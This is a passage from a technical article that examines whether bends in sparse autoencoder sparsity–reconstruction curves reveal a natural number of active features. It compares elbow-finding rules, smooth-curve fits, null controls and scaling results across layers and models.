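A logarithmic error axis changes the look of the curve much more. With no noise, the error at $k = s$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the curve drops off the bottom of the plot. With 1% noise and $s = 20$, the error is 50.5% at $k = 10$, 25.8% at 15, 6.0% at 19 and 1% from 20 onwards. On log-log axes, the slope is −1 at $k = 10$, −2.9 at 15, −16 at 19 and zero after 20. The curve therefore steepens until $k = 20$ and then abruptly becomes flat, whereas people usually use "elbow" to mean a gentle levelling-off.

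The next table gives the point Kneedle selects on three curves, before and after a fourfold increase in the largest $k$. The sharp corner is the one just described. The blurred corner comes from the earlier Poisson example under TopK, with 11 active features on average and 1% noise added. The smooth curve is $0.02 + 0.6/k$, which approximates the curve for features with squared strengths $1/i^2$ and 2% noise.

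| Axes | Sharp corner at 20, sweep 5–80 → 5–320 | Blurred corner, mean 11, sweep 2–32 → 2–128 | Smooth curve, sweep 5–80 → 5–320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 20 → 20 | 13 → 16 | 20 → 40 |
| Logarithmic $k$ | 20 → 20 | 13 → 14 | 15 → 21 |
| Logarithmic error | 20 → 20 | 18 → 21 | 25 → 58 |
| Both logarithmic | 20 → 20 | 19 → 20 | 21 → 37 |

On linear axes with the shorter sweep, the point found is 20 for both the smooth curve and the sharp corner. With the longer sweep, the two points differ. The smooth curve's point moves by at least 40% on every pair of axes, whereas the blurred corner's moves by less than 25%.

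Changing the axes moves Kneedle's point more for the blurred corner. The point moves from 13 to 19 when both axes become logarithmic, because logarithmic error gives weight to the few tokens with so many active features that they still lack latents at high $k$. None of the eight estimates equals the true average of 11. Kneedle's point can therefore be a poor estimate of the average number of active features even when a sweep contains a real bend.

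Logarithmic axes can also produce false bends. The smooth curve in the table still bends near its noise floor when plotted on them. A cliff close to $k = d$ is also suspect, for the reasons in the previous section.

### The L-curve, the scree test and k-means

Other fields have argued about elbow rules for decades, with mixed results. One of the better examples comes from inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp signal from blurred, noisy measurements. An exact solution would greatly magnify the noise, so the solver uses a parameter to control how much of the solution to suppress. The L-curve plots the size of the solution against its misfit to the data as this parameter varies. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, choose the parameter at the corner, defined as the point of greatest curvature on log-log axes.

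They prefer log-log axes partly because a change of units then only shifts the curve, leaving the corner at the same parameter value. On linear axes, for one of the methods they study, the slope of each segment depends only on the measuring instrument, not on the data, and they see "no hope" of telling signal from noise. Hansen, in *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems*, adds that the curve on linear axes is convex for any data. His analysis suggests that on log-log axes, an L-shaped corner appears only when the data contain both signal and noise.

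The L-curve's corner rule thus has theoretical support. Hansen and O'Leary also tested it on 200 noisy versions of each of two model problems. It rarely failed to give a satisfactory parameter and was more reliable than generalised cross-validation, its main competitor.

SAE sweeps should use the log-log axes of the L-curve, but the theory behind the L-curve doesn't apply to them. In an inverse problem, the size of the solution grows sharply once the solver starts to fit noise, and this growth forms one arm of the L. L0 is a count that the researcher controls, and it doesn't grow this way. The closest counterpart in an SAE sweep is the bend at the noise floor, but that bend doesn't measure the number of features.

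Even for inverse problems, the corner can correspond to keeping too many components. In one of Hansen's examples, the signal is very smooth and noise dominates all but the first four components of the data. The corner is clearly visible, but it corresponds to keeping ten, because the size of the solution doesn't start to grow noticeably until the eleventh. Hansen also reports, following work by Vogel, that the corner can drift away from the best parameter as the problem gets larger.

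The scree test, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced in 1966, is closer to the SAE question because it is meant to count something. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from a PCA from largest to smallest. The small eigenvalues form a nearly straight line on the right, and the researcher keeps as many factors as there are points above that line. *Finding the magic number*, a British Psychological Society article, says the obvious criticism of the test is that it is subjective.

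An eigenvalue is the variance that one more component explains, so a scree plot shows the steepness of the PCA error curve, not the curve itself. The same kind of plot is useful for SAEs because a sharp corner in the error curve appears as a sudden drop, whereas if the error follows $k^{-0.5}$, the error removed per latent declines smoothly.

The choice of axis affects this test as well. In a variant called the LEV diagram, the analyst plots the logarithms of the eigenvalues and looks for a straight line. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* compares it with the scree test on measurements of gene activity. Both methods indicate five components on one set of yeast data, where the fifth to fifteenth eigenvalues lie roughly on a line in the LEV diagram. On tumour data, the scree test gives 7 and the LEV diagram gives 12 or 21, while other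 rules give from 3 to about 17. Agreement between several kinds of plot is some evidence for a count, but disagreement this wide suggests that no number stands out.

Schubert's case against elbows in k-means is the most directly relevant, since k-means also produces an error that falls as $k$ grows. Data with three well-separated clusters give an elbow at 3, but uniform data and data from a single normal distribution give plots that look much the same. Schubert ran Kneedle and other rules on these toy data sets with two different upper limits for $k$:

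| Data | True number of clusters | Kneedle, lower limit | Kneedle, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-separated clusters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overlapping clusters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Many blobs | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Uniform | no clusters | 4 | 5 |
| Normal | no clusters | 4 | 6 |

The limits on $k$ were 50 and 100 for the many blobs and 10 and 25 for the rest. Only the answer for well-separated clusters stayed the same at both limits. This matches the calculations for SAE curves, where the elbow moves with the range unless the data have sharp structure. Schubert's general requirement is that adding more values of $k$ must not change the decision once the range includes the best one.

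The answer of 8 for the many blobs has some value. Schubert's own score, which compares the error with the error expected from data without clusters, also shows its largest improvement at 8, where the broad groups separate, and its last improvement at 25. A data set can have structure at two levels, and an elbow rule tends to find the coarser one. For language models, even if the bend at 30 active latents were stable, there could still be a finer decomposition with many more.

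Schubert traces the elbow method to Thorndike, who was not convinced by it either. Thorndike wrote that his curves gave little support for the number of clusters he had expected, and he imagined readers asking, "But what about your *units*?"

### Spacing, and what to report

The spacing of the runs also affects where an elbow appears. Schubert lists a score by Zhang and colleagues that is unaffected by rescaling the error. The score is the drop in error just before a run divided by the drop just after it, minus one. On $k^{-0.5}$ with evenly spaced runs, the score is always highest at the second run, so the "elbow" is wherever the researcher put that run. If each $k$ is double the one before, the score is 0.41 at every interior run, so no run stands out. The L-method, which fits one straight line to each side of a candidate bend, also depends on how the runs are distributed. Fok and Ye report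 that it works best with similar numbers of points on both sides and that a long tail shifts its result to the right. Even spacing in $k$ usually creates such a tail.

Doubling $k$ from run to run avoids the tail but is too coarse to locate a corner. Suppose the sharp corner is at 20, the data have no noise, and the runs are at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Kneedle then gives 16. Adding a run at 128 changes the answer to 32, so a real corner appears to move when the range grows. Noise in a single run can also change the answer. For $k^{-0.5}$ with doublings from 16 to 1,024, Kneedle picks 128, but it would pick 256 if the SAE at 128 came out a little over 2% worse than the curve.

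These calculations suggest a rule for anyone who claims a bend:

- Publish the L0 and the error of every run as numbers, so that readers can redraw the curve on other axes. State the units, the type of each axis, and the elbow rule with its settings.
- Space the runs by a constant ratio, at most 1.2 near the suspected bend. A sweep from 5 to 320 at that ratio takes 24 runs, and coarser steps far from the bend will save some of them.
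- Start at a quarter of the suspected bend or lower, and continue to sixteen times its L0. Apply the elbow rule to the full sweep and again after removing every run above a quarter of the largest L0. In the examples above, a shift of less than 25% pointed to a corner and a shift of 40% or more to a smooth curve.
- Repeat this on all four combinations of linear and logarithmic axes, and give the spread of the answers as the uncertainty in the bend's position. If the bend vanishes on log-log axes, withdraw the claim.

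The range is hard to cover in small models because $k$ should also stay below about a fifth of the dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, that allows an L0 of up to about 460, so the full test works only for bends at 29 or lower. To test a suspected bend at 100, a researcher would have to use a shorter range, which would make a smooth curve harder to rule out.

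## Testing a bend against smooth curves

A bend that remains after a change of axes and range may still be a poor description of the data. If a smooth curve with no more adjustable parameters than a bent one predicts the errors equally well, the sweep gives no reason to single out one value of $k$. Published fits include several smooth curves for comparison, most of them power laws or similar functions.

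### The law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted one formula to the errors that the SAEs reached at convergence. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The error here is the unexplained variance, and the formula holds only for small $k$.

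At a fixed width, the formula is a sum of two power laws in $k$. For $n = 2^{20}$, about a million latents, it becomes

$$L \approx 0.479\,k^{-0.322} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

This simplification and the numbers derived from it below are calculated from the published coefficients and don't appear in the paper. On log-log axes, the slope at any $k$ is an average of −0.322 and −0.085, weighted by how much of the error each term contributes. The first term shrinks faster, so the slope drifts towards −0.085 as $k$ grows, but very slowly, from −0.21 at $k = 8$ to −0.15 at $k = 512$.

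On log-log axes, the slope changes fastest where the two terms are equal, near $k = 12$, so if the curve has a bend, it is there. But the change is so gradual that $k$ would have to grow by a factor of about a hundred million for the first term to go from 90% of the error to 10%. (The factor is $81^{1/(p-q)}$ for exponents $-p$ and $-q$.) On linear axes, the elbow-finding algorithm Kneedle would pick a $k$ of about 102 for the same curve in a sweep from 8 to 512.

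The crossing point also depends heavily on the width:

| Latents | Error | $k$ where the terms are equal | Slope at $k=8$ | Slope at $k=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | $0.508\,k^{-0.177} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$ | 1,100 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| 131,072 | $0.496\,k^{-0.235} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$ | 62 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| 1,048,576 | $0.479\,k^{-0.322} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$ | 12 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| 16,777,216 | $0.457\,k^{-0.439} + 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$ | 5 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

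The published coefficients are rounded, so the crossing could be anywhere from about 10 to 15 for a million latents, and from about 500 to 3,000 for 32,768. Even so, the crossing clearly falls as the number of latents grows. GPT-4 is the same in every row, so a value that drops from the hundreds or thousands to 5 can't be the number of features active in GPT-4.

The second term doesn't contain $n$, so above the crossing more than half of the error is of a kind that extra latents would not remove. Gao and colleagues call this part irreducible loss and suggest that unstructured noise in the activations might cause it. They add that such noise "would explain a bend in the power law", but they mean a bend in the curve of error against width. The term is probably not strictly irreducible. At $k = 1$ it leaves 27% of the error however wide the SAE is, although an infinitely wide SAE would leave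 none. The formula summarises results for the widths they trained and shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond them.

### Power laws outside language models

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind that forecasts the weather. GraphCast represents the atmosphere as 40,962 points on a mesh, each with a vector of 512 numbers. The SAEs reconstruct these vectors at layer 8 of 16. At each of four widths, from 2,048 to 16,384 latents, the squared error follows "an approximate power law in $k$" for $k$ = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.

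This is weak evidence that smooth curves are not limited to text. The paper gives no exponent, and $k = 128$ and $256$ are a quarter and a half of the dimension, where reconstruction gets easier for any data. That leaves three points per width in the range where a bend could be evidence about features. Dead latents also persisted in some of the sparsest SAEs, and width made no measurable difference to the error at the sparse end.

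A cleaner data set comes from O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, vectors from an OpenAI model that each summarise the abstract of one scientific paper. The vectors have 1,536 entries, so the largest $k$ of 128 is only 8% of the dimension, and no SAE had any dead latents at the end of training. The paper prints the error for four values of $k$ at five widths and in two subjects. These are the log-log slopes between neighbouring values of $k$, calculated from those errors:

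| Latents | Astrophysics: 16–32 | 32–64 | 64–128 | Computer science: 16–32 | 32–64 | 64–128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4,608 | −0.41 | −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| 6,144 | −0.41 | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.35 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| 9,216 | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 12,288 | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 |

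In the astrophysics SAEs, the position and size of the largest slope change vary with the number of latents. With 9,216 latents, the largest change is at $k = 64$, where the slope goes from −0.39 to −0.28, and someone who saw only these SAEs might report an elbow there. With 4,608 latents, the largest change is at $k = 32$, and with 3,072 there is hardly any change.

Run-to-run noise could produce all of the slope differences in the table. At $k = 128$, the astrophysics SAE with 6,144 latents has a higher error than the one with 4,608. Its error is about 4% above the value interpolated from the widths on either side, so variation of around 3% per run is plausible. With 3% noise on a sweep of doublings, the difference between neighbouring slopes has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the largest difference in the table is 0.12.

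A single power law fits each of the ten sweeps to within 3%, with exponents between −0.31 and −0.37. The last slope is shallower than the first in nine of the ten, which hints at a slight bend. The GPT-4 formula bends in the same direction, while the curves for the Pythia and Gemma SAEs discussed earlier steepen.

### The Hill curve

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, proposes a smooth curve for patched loss that does contain a special value of L0. It measures the "performance hit", which is the added loss divided by the loss that mean ablation adds. The hit is 0 for a perfect SAE and should approach 1 as an SAE becomes too sparse to reconstruct anything but the average. The post recommends fitting a Hill curve, which biologists use for responses that level off at high doses. With $1/L_0$ as the measure of sparsity, a Hill curve has the form

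$$\text{hit} = \frac{(1/L_0)^h}{K^h + (1/L_0)^h} = \frac{1}{1 + (L_0/L_{1/2})^h}, \qquad L_{1/2} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

At the half-point $L_{1/2}$, the SAE loses half of what mean ablation loses. Well above the half-point, the curve approaches the power law $(L_0/L_{1/2})^{-h}$. On log-log axes, the slope goes from 0 at very low L0 to $-h$ at high L0 and changes fastest at $L_{1/2}$, which can therefore look like the location of a natural bend.

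The post's own fits rule this out. They compare Gated SAEs with baseline SAEs at three places in a language model, and the fitted values of $K$ convert to these half-points:

| Site | Half-point, baseline SAE | Half-point, Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| MLP | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Attention | 3.9 | 0.78 |

Five of the six half-points are below one active latent, and a token can't have 0.16 active latents. The half-point is where the fitted curve would run into its ceiling if someone trained SAEs that sparse. The half-points for the two types of SAE also differ by a factor of five or six at each site, although the language model is the same.

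The fitted half-point also depends on the baseline. If $h = 1$ and every run is well above the half-point, replacing mean ablation with a baseline that adds twice as much loss will halve the fitted half-point. The choice of half is also arbitrary, since one could equally report where the hit reaches 10%.

The Hill curve is a reasonable summary of performance. It has only two fitted numbers (one if $h$ is fixed at 1), and it behaves sensibly for very sparse SAEs, which would break an automatic power-law fit. But in all these fits, runs with an L0 of 20 or more would be on the curve's power-law tail, so they provide little information about the ceiling. The author concedes that some of the plots are hard to distinguish from straight lines with an intercept, or from plain power laws.

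### Elbows in applied work

Very few papers, if any, choose $k$ at an elbow in an SAE's reconstruction error. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) calls "the lack of principled k selection" a core limitation of TopK SAEs, which suggests that elbows are not an accepted solution. Its method avoids choosing $k$ by activating latents until the reconstruction's estimated length matches the input's length.

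*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) takes another route. It trains an SAE on images with sparsemax, a function that sets low scores to exactly zero, so no one has to fix the number of active latents. The SAE used 24 latents per image on average, and TopK and BatchTopK SAEs retrained with $k = 24$ did better in most comparisons. That may be a useful recipe, but it involves no bend. (The elbow near an L0 of 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe is in decoder cosine similarity, not in the error.)

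Several applied papers publish sweeps. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) plots added loss and explained variance against $k$. *SPARC* (2025) trains one set of latents to serve several models or types of input at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a small sweep on Qwen3-1.7B. The only clear use of a knee is in an older paper on a different kind of network, *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders* (2019), where Negri, Bergamini and colleagues use one to set the sparsity penalty. The table lists these alongside the two sweeps above.

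| Work | What the network reconstructs | Horizontal axis | Shape of the error | Does a smooth law do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast, layer 8 | $k$ = 16–256, 5 values | Approximate power law | Yes |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Text embeddings | $k$ = 16–128, 4 values | Falls steadily | Yes, a power law to within 3% |
| *Unveiling Latent Knowledge* | Chemistry model's activations | $k$ | "Diminishing returns" | Probably; the paper calls the loss curve exponential |
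| *SPARC* | Activations of several models | $k$ = 16–256 | Falls steadily | Probably; no bend reported |
| *Discovering Millions* | Qwen3-1.7B | L0 = 80 and 160 | Two points per width | Yes, trivially |
| Negri and colleagues | Protein sequences | Penalty strength | Knee | Not compared |

Any flattening curve shows diminishing returns on linear axes. An exponential curve, unlike a power law, also has a characteristic scale: if the error is $e^{-k/\tau}$, every $\tau$ extra latents divide it by $e$. A correct dictionary of perpendicular features produces such a curve if each feature's squared strength is a fixed fraction $q$ of the one before, since the error left after $k$ latents is then $q^k$. With $q = 0.95$, $\tau$ is about 19, even if hundreds of features are active on every token. A curve can therefore have a characteristic scale without having a corner, and that scale need not be the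 number of active features.

*SPARC* shows a real turning point in a different measure, the error when the latents for one model's activations are used to reconstruct another model's. This error first falls and then rises as $k$ grows, but only if each model chooses its active latents separately. With one shared choice, the error falls over the whole range, so the turning point is a consequence of the selection rule.

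Negri and colleagues make the strongest case for a knee. They trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on synthetic inputs built from 160 known basic features. As they increased the penalty, the error rose slowly until the penalty strength reached about 0.03, then rose quickly. The share of recovered features peaked at this knee. They then trained on 18 families of proteins, fitted two connected line segments to the reconstruction error for each family, and used the penalty where the segments met. The hidden units also correlated best with the species groups the proteins came from around the knee.

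So a knee in an error curve can mark a good dictionary. But the horizontal axis here is the strength of the penalty, and a knee on that axis doesn't give the number of active features. In the earlier JumpReLU example with 11 features, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the error from 0% to only 1%, while raising it to 1.0 increased the error to 38%. The knee occurs where the penalty becomes large enough to turn off features of typical strength, and it would be in the same place with 110 features of the same strength. Negri and colleagues instead read off the size of the dictionary at the knee, estimating it from the units that ever activate.

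Their fit also assumed a sharp bend. They fitted two segments to the region around the knee and did not compare them with a smooth curve. They chose the count of wrong amino acids over the training loss partly because two segments fitted it better.

### Comparing the fits

A fair test lets the bend compete with smooth curves of similar flexibility. With $E$ for the error and $t = \ln k$, five candidates cover most cases:

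| Candidate | Formula | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $E = A k^{-p}$ | 2 |
| Sum of two power laws | $E = A k^{-p} + B k^{-q}$ | 4 |
| Quadratic on log-log axes | $\ln E = a - bt - ct^2$ | 3 |
| Two segments, log-log axes | $\ln E$ is linear in $t$, with one change of slope | 4 |
| Two segments, linear axes | $E$ is linear in $k$, with one change of slope | 4 |

The comparison includes a quadratic because a sum of two power laws with positive coefficients can only flatten on log-log axes, so it cannot fit the Pythia curves, which steepen. Without the quadratic, a bend would fit those curves better simply because no smooth candidate could steepen. The simplest theory, in which features are equally strong, predicts a corner that looks nothing like two straight segments on log-log axes. The comparison therefore also includes a linear version of the two-segment curve, to give that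 theory its best chance.

How well a model fits the runs it was fitted to doesn't settle whether the curve has a real bend. The GPT-4 formula for a million latents, without noise, gives a smooth curve with no corner. Between $k = 8$ and $512$, the best power law stays within about 1.5% of that curve, while the best two-segment line on log-log axes stays within about 0.4%, a fit almost four times as good. The segments meet near $k = 64$, the middle of the sweep on a logarithmic axis. If the sweep ended at 128 instead, they would meet near 32.

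The five candidate curves should be compared by how well they predict runs left out of the fit. The test is to leave out every run at one value of $k$, fit all five curves to the rest, and compare their predictions with the measured error at that $k$, repeating this for every $k$ except the smallest and largest. All seeds at a given $k$ have to be left out together, since otherwise the curves would be fitted to some runs at the same $k$ they are meant to predict. Every candidate, including the one fitted on linear axes, should be scored by the squared difference between predicted and measured $\ln E$, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of axes for the plot.

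The two-segment curve should fit clearly better than the best smooth candidate, and the $k$ where its segments meet should barely change when different runs are left out. If the sum of two power laws fits best instead, its exponents still show how sharp the bend is. The factor $81^{1/(p-q)}$ is about 3 when the exponents differ by 4, which most people would accept as a bend, and about 6,600 when they differ by 0.5.

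These tests need more than the usual number of runs. A curve with four fitted numbers will pass through four points exactly or nearly so, which means four points can't test it. The 24-run sweep suggested in the previous section is long enough. If each run has 3% noise and one fits separate lines to the lower and upper 12 runs, the difference between their slopes has a standard error of about 0.02. A slope change of 0.5 would be unmistakable at that precision, though the drift in the GPT-4 formula, about 0.03 between the two halves, would be barely visible.

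The noise has to be measured, however, and it can vary a great deal along the sweep. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports TopK SAEs on a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions, with three seeds for each $k$:

| $k$ | Mean error | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 0.00210 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.00104 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.00009 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.00010 |

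At $k = 6$, the spread is over 60% of the mean. The means give a slope of −4.6 between 4 and 6 and −2.5 between 6 and 9, which looks like an elbow at 6. A single run one standard deviation below the mean at $k = 6$ would change the slopes to −7.0 and −0.1, a sharp corner. A run one standard deviation above the mean would change them to −3.4 and −3.7, with no flattening. This is an extreme case, since these values of $k$ are at least half the dimension and two exceed it. Still, someone who ran one seed per setting could have reported any of these three curves.

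For a large language model, training several seeds for each of the 24 runs may take too much compute. Three seeds at every third value of $k$ would show how the noise changes along the sweep, and the remaining seeds can go to the runs around the suspected bend. It is important to choose which runs to repeat before looking at the curve, because retraining only the runs that spoil a corner tends to sharpen it.

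### Null controls

If a curve with a bend fits the data better than smooth curves do, the bend is a real property of the sparsity–reconstruction curve, but the model's features may not be the cause. One way to test this is to train the same SAEs on data from which the features have been removed and check whether the bend disappears.

The simplest control is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Estimate the mean vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from a large sample, find a matrix $R$ with $RR^T = \Sigma$, and generate

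$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol\mu + R\mathbf{z},$$

where the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise has the same dimension as the activations and the same principal components, but no sparse features. If the bend appears at the same $k$ in both sweeps, the covariance is enough to explain it.

The PCA curve alone is too weak a control, because a wide dictionary benefits from having many directions to choose from, even on pure noise. In 768 dimensions, a single fixed direction captures on average 0.13% of the squared length of a random vector that varies equally in all directions. The best of 16,384 random directions captures about 2%, roughly sixteen times as much. Only a control SAE trained on the noise includes this advantage.

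Real activations include a few very long vectors that can dominate the pooled error and may have nothing to do with sparse features. Gaussian noise lacks these vectors, but scaling every vector to length one in both data sets removes this difference. The noise control works only for reconstruction error, because patching noise into a language model in place of its activations would ruin the predictions at every $k$.

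A second control uses the same architecture with random weights, to show how much of the curve comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GraphCast and found latents that rose and fell with the day and the seasons, much as in the trained model. They compared the two networks' latents, not their error curves. These cycles are in the weather data, and random layers preserve them. An untrained language model would similarly preserve a lot of information about the current token. If its curve bends where the trained model's does, the bend probably reflects the statistics of text. If the trained model's curve bends but the curves for the untrained model and the Gaussian control do not, training is a likely cause.

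It can also help to keep the real activations and randomise the dictionary instead. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of vectors that summarise satellite data, includes a baseline BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains as usual. If a sweep of such SAEs has the same bend, the learned directions can't be responsible for it.

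The controls need the same widths, values of $k$, training budgets and numbers of seeds as the main sweep. They should also go through the same comparison of fits, which was meant to replace judging bends by eye. The fitted change of slope at the suspected bend should be larger for the real activations than for any control, by several times the spread between seeds.

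## Repeating the sweep across layers, models and inputs

If a bend reflects a natural number of active features, it should reappear in sweeps with another random seed or at the next layer, and any shift in its position should be explainable. This recurrence is necessary, but it is weaker evidence for a natural number than one might expect.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on layer 6 of GPT-2 from five seeds, with and without an extra penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty hardly changed the SAEs' place on the trade-off curve, with L0 going from 64.0 to 63.5 and their main error measure staying at 13.9%. But among the 50 latents whose removal hurt the language model most, the share with a close match in an SAE from another seed rose from 6% to 95%. SAEs can therefore sit at almost the same point on the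 curve whether or not their latents agree across seeds. A bend that recurs across seeds is probably not training noise, but the SAEs behind it may have learned different latents each time.

Results from neighbouring layers are also correlated, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and leaves most of the vector unchanged. A bend that appears at layer 12 but not at layers 11 and 13 is therefore probably noise, and a bend at all three is little more than one observation. Comparing early layers with late ones, or one model with another, is more informative.

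### Scaling fits at 68 layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison across layers. It evaluates 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. These cover the residual stream at all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model. Every layer has SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model. Three layers in each model also have SAEs of other widths.

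At each layer they fitted the error $L$ as a function of the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$\ln L = a + \beta_n \ln n + \beta_k \ln k + \gamma \ln n \,\ln k.$$

They were mainly interested in how fast the error falls with width, which the exponent $\alpha(k) = -(\beta_n + \gamma \ln k)$ measures. At $k = 50$, this exponent is high in the first layers, low in the middle, and peaks about five sixths of the way through the network. The peak is within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value for GPT-4 at the same relative depth.

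That match means little, since the GPT-4 formula includes a floor (the irreducible loss of the previous section) and the formula above does not. At the six layers with enough widths, the researchers also fitted a version with a floor,

$$L = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

In the 2B model this gives exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. Without the floor, the exponents at the same three layers range from 0.23 down to 0.12. Most of the apparent difference between these layers therefore comes from the floor $B(k)$.

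Zaher and colleagues relate the variation to the shape of the cloud of activation vectors. They estimate the cloud's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move locally without leaving the cloud. In both models, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension have higher floors. However, they compare only three layers per model, and unrelated orderings would match in both models by chance one time in 36.

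The evidence on the exponents is better. The two shape measures predict the exponents of whole blocks of layers left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model. A cubic function of depth has an $R^2$ of only −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average. So the scaling of SAEs changes with depth for an identifiable reason, at least within the Gemma 2 family.

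### Does any layer bend in k?

The study reports no bend in $k$ at any layer, but it wasn't designed to find one. At a fixed width, the formula without a floor is a straight line in $\ln k$ with slope $\beta_k + \gamma \ln n$, so the fitted curve cannot bend, whatever the data. With the floor, the formula is a sum of two power laws in $k$, which can only flatten gradually. The researchers also tried a formula with a "soft knee", but in width rather than $k$.

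One of their checks provides some indirect evidence. They left out one sparsity level at a time, interpolated its error from the remaining levels, and compared the result with the measured error. The median $R^2$ was 0.998 in the 2B model and 0.9996 in the 9B model.

Suppose a curve has five runs, each with about twice the L0 of the one before, and a typical slope of −0.3 on log-log axes. If the slope changed by 0.5 at one of the middle runs, interpolating across that run would give an error of roughly 15%, and $R^2$ would fall to around 0.95. Most of the Gemma Scope curves have a higher $R^2$, so they can't have a bend that strong at a measured L0. However, 7% of the curves in the 2B model and 2% of those in the 9B model have an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less. Those curves would be a good place to look for a bend, although a single badly trained SAE would also lower $R^2$.

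The pattern of errors across layers is also evidence against strong bends. In both models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, dips, and rises sharply at the end. This profile looks much the same at low and high L0. If one layer had a sharp bend at 50 active latents and its neighbours did not, its error relative to theirs would change between the sparse and dense SAEs. However, the comparison uses wide ranges of L0, so it would miss gentle bends.

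The geometric account suggests a place where a bend *might* appear. Near any point, a curved $d$-dimensional surface is approximately flat, and $d$ latents can cover the flat part. Describing how it curves away takes up to $d(d+1)/2$ further directions. Curvature should therefore stop limiting the reconstruction once

$$k \ge d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}.$$

Zaher and colleagues estimate $d$ at about 15 to 26 for the six layers, which puts this threshold between 135 and 377 active latents. A bend there would be a real property of the model's activations and would move between layers as $d$ changed. But it would reflect the dimension of the surface, which could be the same with many features or few.

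Curved features also make L0 ambiguous, because how much one such feature adds to it can depend on the SAE's width. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle, a toy version of a feature like the day of the week. Wider SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs gained little from extra latents, so it is unclear how much this happens in language models.

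All of the Gemma results are for the residual stream. The Hill-curve fits in the previous section are a rough guide to the other sites. Their half-points are about the same for the MLP as for the residual stream, but four to five times higher for attention. If the curves are similarly steep, an SAE on attention outputs needs four to five times as many active latents to keep its loss to the same fraction of the loss from mean ablation. An L0 read off the curve for one site shouldn't be reused at another.

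### One direction with most of the variance

Massive activations can cause a very steep drop at the left end of a curve. These are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. They put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

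If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

$$E(k) = w\,E_{\text{PC1}}(k) + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}(k).$$

At $k = 64$, the SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the total error was very close to $(1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$. When $w$ is close to 1, this total can be small even if $E_{\text{rest}}$ is large. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

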